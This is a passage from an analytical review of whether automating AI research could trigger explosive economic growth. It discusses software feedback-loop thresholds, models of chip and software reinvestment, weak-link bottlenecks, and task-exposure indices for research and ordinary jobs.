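Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 100 and A is 50, capability is 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. If capability worked this way, past data would show rapid algorithmic progress, but automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making progress.

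Gundlach's results don't show that we live in that world. Developers expected to have more computing power each year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they could look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as many university researchers already do. Nobody knows how much progress of this kind is possible. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust any forecast that assumes algorithmic progress would continue at its past rate, or accelerate, on a fixed stock of chips.

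### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the loop's present strength without first settling how researchers and computing power combine. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1:

returns to research × rise in research effort per point of AI capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into a single score. For the returns to research they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the third quantity they use 6.5, because a 1 percent rise in training compute has typically added about 0.065 points to a model's score, and they assume that a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

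They have almost no direct evidence for the second quantity, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

For AI research to sustain its own progress, each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. That extra effort would make algorithms about 15 percent more efficient, which would add another point. If research effort rose by less, each round of improvement would be weaker than the last. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and its lower-scoring predecessor, Opus 4.7.

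For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues take a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. They assume that AI gave no such benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives

ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

or about 9 percent per point. The product of the three quantities is then about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to raise research productivity almost 12-fold.

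The result changes a lot with the inputs. The next table changes one of them at a time.

| Assumption | Rise in research effort needed per point | Rise estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| AI doubles staff productivity | 15% | 4% |
| AI quadruples staff productivity, but staff are a third of research input | 15% | 3% |

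The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that covers all stages of AI development. If it is right and research inputs still only tripled, the loop may already have passed the threshold. The last two rows correct the survey figure and seem more realistic. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also note that total research effort rises less than staff productivity, because research needs computing power too. In a separate survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to twofold.

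The comparison has other weak points. The survey appeared in a report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points aren't quite comparable. The 6.5 figure depends on algorithms and computing power being interchangeable, which Gundlach's findings contradict. The returns to research would be lower if research inputs have recently grown faster than threefold, and they may have, now that companies use more computing power for AI that writes research code.

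The 9 percent is also an average, and the gain per point is probably rising. If productivity rose by half over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight, the recent gain would be about 12 percent per point. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold. In a note for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The calculation is most useful for showing which data AI companies would need to publish. It modestly supports the view that the loop wasn't sustaining itself by mid-2026, but gives very little guidance about 2027.

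### More AI researchers, or more capable ones?

A single measure of progress doesn't distinguish AI's capability from its efficiency. Tadepalli points out that the standard formula implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this implication, Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that still need people. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

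Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI's capability and efficiency to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. If people still had to do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour could raise output only about sixfold, based on Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, but the AI workforce doesn't grow, so it can't keep up as ideas get harder to find.

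Each condition has its own return, which must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 by a growth rate of 0.86 for research staff, both in logarithms, and gets 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI completes half of the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.93 a year, and he attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software. He also estimates how research work is divided between short and long tasks, which implies that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The return on capability is then

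(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

where 1.31 describes how quickly long tasks become rarer.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of the draws, the capability condition in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. He warns that 49 percent isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The efficiency condition was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws, so he considers efficiency the more likely bottleneck.

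The efficiency figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree widely. The estimate based on the falling price of using AI is 1.17 and gets half the weight. Using it alone would raise the return on efficiency to 1.36. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for gains that don't depend on scale is 0.09, and using it alone would cut the return to about 0.1. The estimated return on capability, 3.5, is less secure than it looks, because it relies on a figure of 1.31 based on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of more than one hour lowers that figure to 0.52 and the return to about 1.4.

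This model doesn't conflict with the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, because the two address different periods. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually become strong enough if capability and efficiency kept responding to research as they have recently. The loop could well be too weak today and pass the threshold as AI takes over more tasks.

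The larger problem is that Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power that experiments need. If experiments are a serious bottleneck, progress could still slow down even when both of his conditions hold. His model could also be too pessimistic, because it treats AI that is better than any human at choosing research directions as merely more efficient.

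### How fast and for how long?

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if full automation arrived and no other bottleneck appeared. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields of AI gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

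A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6, whereas in most models duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. With λ at 1 and the same ratio of λ to β, a tenfold speed-up takes longer, but still only about 23 months. It also requires software to become about 4,000 times as efficient, compared with about 370 times in the original calculation, so there must be far more room for improvement before software reaches its physical limits.

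Some improvements will certainly run out. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI cuts the computing power for that process to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, a real acceleration that ends when the easier process can't be improved further. They cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1 percent.

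Extra researchers also can't easily shorten some steps, such as large training runs, which can last three months or more. Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, the infinite growth predicted by the simplest formulas is impossible, however large the improvements become, though growth could still be faster than exponential. Developers could shorten the rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

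Davidson and Houlden try to account for both the initial speed-up and the limits of software. They guess that a software-driven intelligence explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. The three years include progress that would normally have come from more computing power as well as better software. So even people who take the software feedback loop seriously mostly expect a burst of several years' progress rather than endless acceleration.

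## Would faster AI research speed up the whole economy?

Several years of AI progress in one year would not raise GDP much unless companies used the better systems to produce things that customers pay for. For growth to keep rising after that, the extra output would have to fund more chips, machines and research.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide what AI can do into narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The software feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. AI systems could get much better at speeding up training code, with each improvement making the next easier to find, without getting any better at running a hotel or negotiating with a supplier.

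Cunningham and colleagues suggest that ordinary scaling might take AI past human ability at improving algorithms but not at other practical work, where a lack of data could hold it back. One reason this could happen is that developers can easily check whether training code runs faster, so they can test thousands of changes and train AI on the results, but they have no such test for running a hotel. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems.

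For broad capabilities to accelerate along with AI research, the condition is

strength of the AI research loop + change in pass-through > 1

When algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, the strength of the loop is the percentage rise in the flow of new improvements, pass-through is the percentage rise in broad capabilities, and the second term is the percentage change in pass-through. If pass-through is constant, the second term is zero and this is the ordinary condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

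Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, but pass-through falls by 0.3 percent for every 1 percent gain in efficiency. Once efficiency has doubled, algorithms improve about 15 percent faster than before, but a given improvement adds about 19 percent less to broad capabilities. Broad capabilities therefore grow about 7 percent more slowly, even though AI research has sped up.

In practice, the distinction between narrow and broad acceleration is less sharp. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to also speed up other work whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. Breakthroughs in computational chemistry could lead to new materials. AI might also discover algorithms that learn from very few examples or keep learning while in use, which could quickly make it better at messier work. Narrow progress could plausibly become broad this way, but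 the research loop could run for some time without making such a discovery.

There is little evidence on how much output rises when AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. Executives may be poor forecasters of a technology that changes this quickly, and their answers also depend on how slowly firms adopt it. But these figures give no sign that output has risen nearly in proportion to recent gains in AI capability.

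### Feedback through investment

If more capable AI raises output, the extra income can pay for more computing power, as in *GATE*'s reinvestment loop. Developers can use that computing power to train larger models, so the loop doesn't require better algorithms. They can also use it to run more experiments, easing a compute shortage that might otherwise stall automated AI research.

The estimates by Cunningham and colleagues can be used to work out roughly how strong this loop would have to be. On their most generous figures, the AI research loop currently has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself. If researchers make up a third of research costs and computing power the rest, the investment loop would fill the gap when

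0.56 + 6.5 × (1 + 2/3) × x = 1

The 0.56 is the present strength of the research loop, and 6.5 is an estimate of how strongly AI capability responds to computing power. The 1 represents computing power for training, and the 2/3 represents computing power for research. The x is the rise in spending on computing power that follows from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it comes to about 4 percent. With a lower estimate of how much AI helps researchers, x is about 7.5 percent.

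If spending on computing power is a constant share of GDP, each point would have to raise GDP by at least 4 percent. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 would then have nearly doubled GDP, but GDP did not grow that much.

A single AI company could come much closer, because revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year. For a company that gained 16 points a year, that would be about 7 percent more revenue per point. However, some of the growth comes from customers discovering uses for existing models. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the spending is funded more by investors' expectations than by current revenue. Investors could keep AI progress accelerating for a while with little effect on GDP beyond building data centres, but eventually they would want their money back.

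### A condition for explosive growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the research and investment loops in one model. They call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising, whatever the starting rate. The model covers ordinary production, AI software research, chip research and general research, which means research in all other fields.

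In a simplified version of these loops, AI's effective computing power is its software efficiency times chip performance per dollar times the money invested in chips. If AI does a fifth of the work in a field of research, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, then 1 percent more computing power adds 0.2 percent to research effort with the same human researchers. Multiplying this by the field's returns to research gives the resulting progress. Progress in software or chips raises effective computing power directly, while progress in other fields raises output, which pays for more chips.

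Growth is explosive if 1 percent more computing power leads, through all these loops together, to more than 1 percent of further growth in computing power. With the calibration used by Davidson and colleagues, the condition is approximately

production + software research + 5 × chip research + 0.5 × general research > 1

where each name stands for the share of that sector's tasks that AI does.

Production has a weight of 1 because output pays for chips. If AI did all ordinary work, 1 percent more computing power would eventually raise output by 1 percent, and therefore investment in chips by 1 percent. Software research also has a weight of 1. This weight is its returns to research, r, and the value is within the range of published estimates.

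Chip research has the largest weight because chips have improved much faster than research effort has grown. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the number of transistors on a chip rose by about 35 percent a year for decades, while the industry's research effort rose by about 7 percent a year, a ratio of 5 to 1. Each doubling of performance required only about 15 percent more research effort than the one before.

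For general research, the β of 3 used earlier gives an elasticity of about a third. The investment that follows raises it to about 0.55, close to the weight of 0.5.

| What AI does | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 13 percent of tasks in every sector | 0.13 × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.5) | 0.98 |
| 20 percent of chip research only | 0.20 × 5 | 1.00 |
| All software research only | 1 × 1 | 1.00 |
| All general research only | 1 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
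| All software research and 5 percent of everything else | 1 + 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.5) | 1.33 |

With these rounded weights, the threshold for explosive growth is 13.3 percent automation in every sector. Automating all software research and nothing else also only just reaches the threshold. Computing power would then grow at a steady rate, and a small amount of automation anywhere else would make growth explosive. Automating all general research would not be enough on its own, because ideas across the economy get harder to find too quickly.

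In chip research, when AI does 20 percent of the work, a doubling of computing power raises research effort by about 15 percent, which is just enough to produce the next doubling. But this loop would be much slower than the one in software. Engineers can install a better algorithm on existing chips, whereas a manufacturer has to build a better chip, perhaps in a new factory, and customers have to buy it and find electricity for it. Local opposition can add to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

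The weight of 5 also comes from a period when manufacturers could keep making transistors smaller. If physical limits cut the weight to 2, AI would have to do either half of all chip research or 22 percent of the tasks in every sector to reach the threshold. Chip research accounts for two-thirds of the sum in the 13 percent case, so that case depends heavily on chips continuing to improve at their historical rate.

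### Explosive growth within six years

Davidson and colleagues simulate the scenario in the last row of the table. They calibrate the simulation to recent trends in AI progress and assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The equations then reach infinite values within six years, which is best understood as a very rapid acceleration in growth.

Output would respond late in this scenario. In the simplified version of the model, when AI does 5 percent of production and general research, 1 percent more effective computing power eventually raises output by only 0.075 percent, so doubling output would take about a 10,000-fold increase in computing power. For most of the six years, the acceleration would probably be hard to detect in GDP, even though it would be obvious to people who build AI.

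The scenario would still hold if returns to software research were somewhat lower, since the sum stays above 1 as long as the weight on software exceeds about 0.68. But if scarce experimental compute cut the weight to 0.5, the sum would be 0.83 and growth would not be explosive. More investment in chips would eventually relieve the shortage, though perhaps not within six years.

Automating even 5 percent of ordinary work in the United States would replace the work of about 8 million of the country's roughly 160 million workers. The country spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so this would replace about as much paid labour as automating all research. Chip research employs a tiny part of the workforce, so automating a fifth of it would replace far less labour than automating even 1 percent of ordinary jobs.

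The weights therefore understate how much an hour of automated research adds to the acceleration compared with an hour of ordinary work. They also make a broad scenario look easier to reach than it would be. To do 13 percent of everything, AI would have to replace the work of about 21 million Americans, in jobs as varied as nursing and roofing. People who expect automation to start in research could more easily imagine AI doing all software research and very little else, which is only the borderline case.

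These shares also can't be compared with those of Jones and Tonetti, who count a task as automated if any machine does it, including a tractor or a spreadsheet. They estimate that machines already did 81 percent of tasks in US private business in 2023. The 5 and 13 percent must refer to work that AI takes over from people, since otherwise growth would have exploded long ago.

### Growth held back by human tasks

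Jones and Tonetti use their weak-links model to forecast the effects of AI, and most of their results are far less dramatic. They begin with software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. If machines became infinitely productive at everything software does today, GDP would rise by 2 percent with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent with their preferred elasticity of 0.3. The gains are small because tasks that software doesn't do, such as electrical work, would still limit output.

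They then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be half of all paid labour and a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by less than 20 percent. This assumes that the people who used to do cognitive work remain idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, GDP would rise by about 48 percent. That would still be a one-time rise, and small compared with what many AI developers expect.

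In the full forecasts, automation can spread. Research produces ideas, which improve machines much more than they improve people, so companies automate more tasks. The extra output pays for more machines and more research. Research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so automation advances at the same pace in both.

In the March 2026 version, if machines across the economy keep improving at their historical pace, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

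This faster scenario illustrates what would happen if all machines improved like computers. It is hard to treat as a forecast because it starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate.

Jones and Tonetti also compare two outcomes for the last tasks left to people. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. But if machines improve at their historical pace, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years. For this century, then, how quickly AI takes over the other tasks matters more than whether it ever takes over the last ones.

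### Why the forecasts differ so much

The two models have similar thresholds. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, growth is explosive if

(1/3) × [0.5 + (0.36 / 0.64) × m] > 1

when machines take over all but a vanishing share of tasks. The 1/3 is the returns to research, the same value that a β of 3 gives, and 0.5 measures how much new ideas improve people. The letter m measures how much they improve machines. Capital's share of income is 0.36, and dividing it by 0.64 adds the effect of the investment that follows.

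The left side is about 0.95 when m is about 4, its value for all private business, and about 2 when m is about 10, its value for computers. That puts the computer scenario further above the threshold than Davidson and colleagues' 1.33, but its explosion takes about 40 years instead of six. Whether an economy has passed the threshold is therefore a very poor guide to when growth will take off.

Much of the difference in timing comes from the elasticity of substitution. Suppose AI does a fifth of the tasks in chip research and becomes a million times as productive at them. With an elasticity of 1, as in the simplified model above, total research effort rises about 16-fold and would keep rising as AI improved. With an elasticity of 0.3, it can never rise by more than 38 percent, even if all the researchers AI replaced move to the remaining tasks. Automating the first fifth of chip research would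 then do very little to start an explosion.

Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, because each newly automated task removes a bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.3, if AI took over half of the remaining human tasks every year, the effective workforce would grow about 2.7-fold a year. At the past automation rate of 1.7 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate, it would grow only about 2.5 percent a year. Their computer scenario starts at an automation rate of about 4 percent, which adds about 6 percent a year. A lower elasticity therefore makes it much more important to know how quickly AI will take over new tasks, and history may be a poor guide if AI can learn many different jobs at once.

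The models also start at very different speeds. Jones and Tonetti model a single stock of ideas, which grows by 1 percent a year in 2020, with no separate sector for AI research. In the six-year simulation, the acceleration comes from the efficiency of AI software, which has been roughly tripling each year. At that rate, software can go through several rounds of feedback while the general stock of ideas barely changes. Because Jones and Tonetti's model has no separate AI sector, it cannot show AI research speeding up well before the rest of the economy.

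*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links. Weak links can't be the whole explanation, because both forecasts by Jones and Tonetti use the same elasticity of 0.3, yet growth in 2040 ranges from a little over 2 percent to nearly 10. The forecasts differ in how fast machines improve and take over tasks. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly on the view that automation will come sooner than Charles Jones is willing to consider.

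Some evidence supports the idea of weak links. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US income paid for the use of computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though computing power grew enormously. One would expect this if more computing power is a poor substitute for everything else companies need. But computers in that period could do only some tasks. If AI made computing power useful for many more kinds of work, the share could rise again.

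In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that growth can accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so he expects the large gains to come late. He and Davidson and colleagues therefore agree that automation could eventually produce explosive growth. The six-year result assumes that AI can already do all software research and a twentieth of other work, while Jones and Tonetti are mainly forecasting how long it would take to automate that much and more. The six years therefore start when AI reaches that level, and the slow forecasts are no reassurance to anyone who believes it will do so soon.

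### How growth accounts would record an explosion

If AI research caused explosive growth, most of it might appear in official statistics as the result of investment. When a new chip does twice the work of an old one for the same price, statisticians who adjust prices for quality count it as twice as much capital. A bank that replaces its old chips is then recorded as having more capital per worker, which economists call capital deepening. The research behind the chip can appear as TFP growth in the chip industry, but that industry is small and may be in another country.

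Gains from better software, by contrast, are more likely to appear as TFP. If an algorithm lets a company do twice as much with chips it already owns, its recorded stock of chips doesn't change. Statisticians may count the algorithm itself as an asset, but they usually value a company's in-house research by what it cost. If AI researchers did a century's worth of work in a month on $1 billion of computing power, statisticians could record it as $1 billion of research. The same improvement in AI could therefore count mainly as capital or mainly as TFP, depending on whether it came from chips or software.

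As machines took over more work, growth accounting would attribute still more growth to capital. In the earlier example from Trammell and Korinek, machines do all the work, and technological progress of 1 percent a year supports growth of 20 percent. Growth accounting would attribute 19 percentage points to capital and 1 to TFP. Even if research caused all of the TFP growth, only a twentieth of total growth would be attributed to it.

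Without that 1 percent of technological progress, growth would eventually stop, so one could reasonably credit research with all 20 percentage points of growth. But if technology had kept improving without machines taking over people's work, capital's share would have stayed at about a third and growth would have been 1.5 percent. By the same reasoning, broad automation caused 18.5 of the 20 points.

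The six-year simulation has the same problem. Software research supplies 1.00 of the total feedback strength of 1.33, and automation everywhere else supplies 0.33. The explosion requires both, because the sum falls far below 1 without automated software research, and to exactly 1 without the 5 percent of automation elsewhere, which is too low for growth to accelerate.

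## Does research need skills that AI will acquire late?

The six-year simulation assumes that AI learns software research before most other jobs, and the argument from timing extends this assumption to research in general. In their Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett instead predict that AI will first take over a large share of conventional jobs across many industries, and that science will speed up greatly only once AI can handle messy, complex work in the real world.

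### Fourteen tasks of a medical scientist

The evidence comes from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in more than 900 occupations. It gives 14 tasks for medical scientists and rates the importance of each. Erdil and Barnett asked whether a worker could do each task by abstract reasoning alone, meaning the linguistic, logical or mathematical ability used to write reports, program or prove theorems. They answered yes for only one of the five most important tasks.

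| Importance | Task | Abstract reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Following safety procedures with toxic materials | No |
| 91 | Evaluating the effects of drugs, pesticides and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Planning and directing studies of disease | No |
| 87 | Preparing and analysing tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardizing drug dosages and manufacturing procedures | Yes |

Erdil and Barnett also answered yes for teaching, writing articles, applying for grants, conferring with health departments and advising other professionals, bringing the total to six of the 14 tasks. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that also need complex use of a computer, and those that need someone to be physically present. GPT-4.5 placed much of the work in the last two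 groups. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI could fully automate research only if it could operate software, coordinate with people, keep long projects on track and carry out experiments. They argue that AI would already have taken over many routine jobs by the time it could do all this.

Several of their labels are debatable. They count conferring with health departments as abstract reasoning, but elsewhere they say research requires coordination with others in addition to reasoning. Standardizing drug dosages also counts as abstract reasoning, although somebody has to run the trials that supply the data. Planning a study does not, although the planner may never enter a laboratory. GPT-4.5 assigned the labels based on short task descriptions, and the article reports no check of them against how researchers spend their time.

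The "no" label also combines two obstacles, physical work and managing long projects on a computer, that AI may overcome at very different times. Four of the eight tasks clearly require physical work: handling toxic materials, testing substances, preparing samples and operating laboratory equipment. The other four are planning studies, developing new methods, studying how the body works and investigating the causes of disease. These involve some laboratory work, but an AI system that could manage a long project on a computer could do much of them without a robot. Using a computer already looks like less of an obstacle than it did in early 2025. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) assumes that a current AI system can plan, browse the web and work in standard office software through the worker's own account.

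Even if every label were right, Erdil and Barnett's conclusion would also need the premise that research requires every skill other jobs require, and more. AI then couldn't master research without mastering those jobs too. The premise roughly holds for bookkeeping, since a system that can run a research project for months can probably reconcile invoices. It doesn't hold for nursing or roofing, which require physical and social skills that a mathematician never uses at work. Erdil and Barnett mention retail workers, real estate agents and IT professionals as examples of common jobs, but they didn't sort the tasks of any of them.

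### How ordinary jobs compare

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists scores that allow this comparison. A task scores 1 if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure score is the average of its tasks' scores.

| Occupation | Kind of work | Exposure score |
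|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | Research | 1.000 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | Ordinary | 0.783 |
| Physicists | Research | 0.700 |
| Network and computer systems administrators | Ordinary | 0.700 |
| Computer and information research scientists | Research | 0.600 |
| General office clerks | Ordinary | 0.571 |
| Medical scientists | Research | 0.500 |
| Real estate sales agents | Ordinary | 0.439 |
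| Chemists | Research | 0.385 |
| Retail salespersons | Ordinary | 0.375 |

Medical scientists score above retail and real estate workers but below IT workers, all ordinary jobs that Erdil and Barnett mention. Average scores by occupational group are 0.602 for office and administrative support, 0.461 for the sciences, 0.146 for food preparation and 0.069 for construction. Using the same labels, Mouchel and colleagues calculate that about 28 percent of American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. Medical scientists are therefore roughly level with, or ahead of, nearly three-quarters of the workforce. If the labels are accurate, Erdil and Barnett are right that AI can help clerks sooner than laboratory scientists, but wrong to extend this to most other jobs.

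The labels deserve limited trust. According to Mouchel and colleagues, GPT-4 generated them in 2023 without evidence about the tasks or workplaces. Mathematicians' perfect score means that GPT-4 rated a language model as able to halve the time for all 11 of their tasks, which looks generous for the models of 2023. The short task descriptions also don't show how hard a task is, since the same words can describe a routine proof or a famous unsolved problem.

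The scores also depend on how much credit to give a task that AI could speed up only with additional software. An occupation could score 0.5 because AI can already speed up half its tasks and software wouldn't help with the rest, or because AI could speed up all of them once someone builds the right software. The first occupation would score 0.5 however much credit such tasks got, but the second would score 0 with no credit and 1 with full credit. When Mouchel and colleagues varied this credit from none to full, the number of American workers in occupations above 0.5 rose from 5.5 million to 74.1 million on the 2023 labels. Evidence about AI can't settle which figure is right, because that depends on whether one wants to describe what is possible today or, as in the argument from timing, what could become possible later.

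Mouchel and colleagues also built a newer index, in which seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) rated each task. The models had to break a task into parts and base their rating on the part that takes the most time. Court reporters' scores fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while market research analysts' rose from 0.50 to 0.89. Office and administrative support was among the three occupational groups whose scores fell most, so its lead over the sciences narrowed. This index also has weaknesses. The models are small, no outside experts checked their labels, and the version behind these figures gives more weight to models whose answers match how people use Anthropic's Claude, and people mostly use Claude for knowledge work.

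*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) gives a ranking that is consistent with the view of Erdil and Barnett's critics. It applies Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find abstract reasoning easier than the perception and movement that people find effortless. It ranks management, science and engineering as the most exposed categories, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. However, its five most exposed occupations include pharmacy technicians, which the paper says may be a classification error. Together, these indices support only a rough ordering, in which desk work is more exposed than manual work and the position of research depends on the field and the index.

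### Speeding up a job without automating it

Exposure scores measure whether AI could make people much faster, whereas Erdil and Barnett write about AI that takes over a researcher's whole job. Research could speed up a lot before that happens. How much depends on the tasks that still take human time. The next table assumes that a researcher has 14 equally long tasks and must finish all of them to produce each result.

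| What AI does | Output per researcher, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| Doubles the speed of six tasks | 1.27 |
| Does six tasks in no time | 1.75 |
| Doubles the speed of all 14 tasks | 2 |
| Does ten tasks in no time | 3.5 |
| Does 13 tasks in no time | 14 |

If AI did the six reasoning tasks instantly, the other eight would still take as long as before, so output could rise at most 1.75-fold. An assistant that doubled the speed of all 14 tasks would help more. The ten-task row shows the effect of AI also learning the four other tasks that depend less on manual work, which would double the limit to 3.5-fold. The last few tasks matter most, since going from 13 tasks to 14 removes the limit altogether.

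In practice, tasks take different amounts of time, and a task's importance is a poor guide to how long it takes. Following safety procedures is the most important task on the medical scientists' list, but it may add only minutes to an experiment. The limit would be fivefold if the six reasoning tasks took up 80 percent of a scientist's week, but only 1.25-fold if they took up 20 percent.

### Reorganizing the work

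The limit also assumes that researchers keep producing results the same way. With AI to plan studies and reanalyse old data, they might need fewer experiments per discovery. If this halved the time spent on all eight remaining tasks, output would rise 3.5-fold instead of 1.75-fold. A laboratory could also hand the bench work to technicians, who usually need less training than scientists. Output per scientist could then rise above the limit, although output per person employed would not.

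Machines may also take over some of the bench work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists repetitive laboratory procedures, literature searches, data cleaning and standard programming among the activities likely to become more automated. This seems reasonable for laboratory procedures, because a laboratory can standardize its containers and benches, whereas a roofer has to work with roofs as they are. Scientists would still verify results, investigate failures and supervise the automated laboratories. The paper warns that junior researchers could lose the routine work that builds their expertise. If that happens, a laboratory that speeds up now may later run short of people who can judge its results.

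*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order of tasks matters too. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the three middle steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, a person can check only the final report instead of the result of each step.

Suppose a project has five steps that each take a person ten hours, and AI can do three consecutive steps, succeeding at each 90 percent of the time. Checking AI's work takes a person four hours, and when AI fails, it tries again and the check has to be repeated. If the person checks each of the three steps separately, the project takes an average of 33.3 hours of human work instead of 50. If the person checks only the report at the end of the three steps, AI gets all three right 73 percent of the time,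 and the project takes an average of 25.5 hours. But if AI can do only the first, third and fifth steps, each has to be checked separately, and the project takes 33.3 hours. Automating three steps can therefore raise output per hour of human work by 50 percent or almost double it, depending on whether the steps are consecutive.

Chaining can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that people do better. Suppose AI succeeds at building the analysis only 30 percent of the time. Considered alone, that step should go to a person, who would take ten hours, because repeatedly checking AI's work would take 13.3. But giving the analysis to a person would break the chain, and the project would take 38.9 hours. If AI did all three middle steps, the project would take 36.5 hours, and people would do only two of the five steps.

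Demirer and colleagues find signs of this pattern in data on how people use Claude. AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. When two workflows have the same share of steps suited to AI, people use AI for fewer steps in the one where those steps are scattered. The researchers relied on a language model to order the tasks in most occupations, but they found similar results for business processes whose order practitioners had documented. The evidence is observational, but it is a good reason not to predict automation by counting the tasks suited to AI. It also suggests that gains may come in jumps, because a small improvement in AI can make it worthwhile to automate a much longer run of steps.

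### Research at a desk

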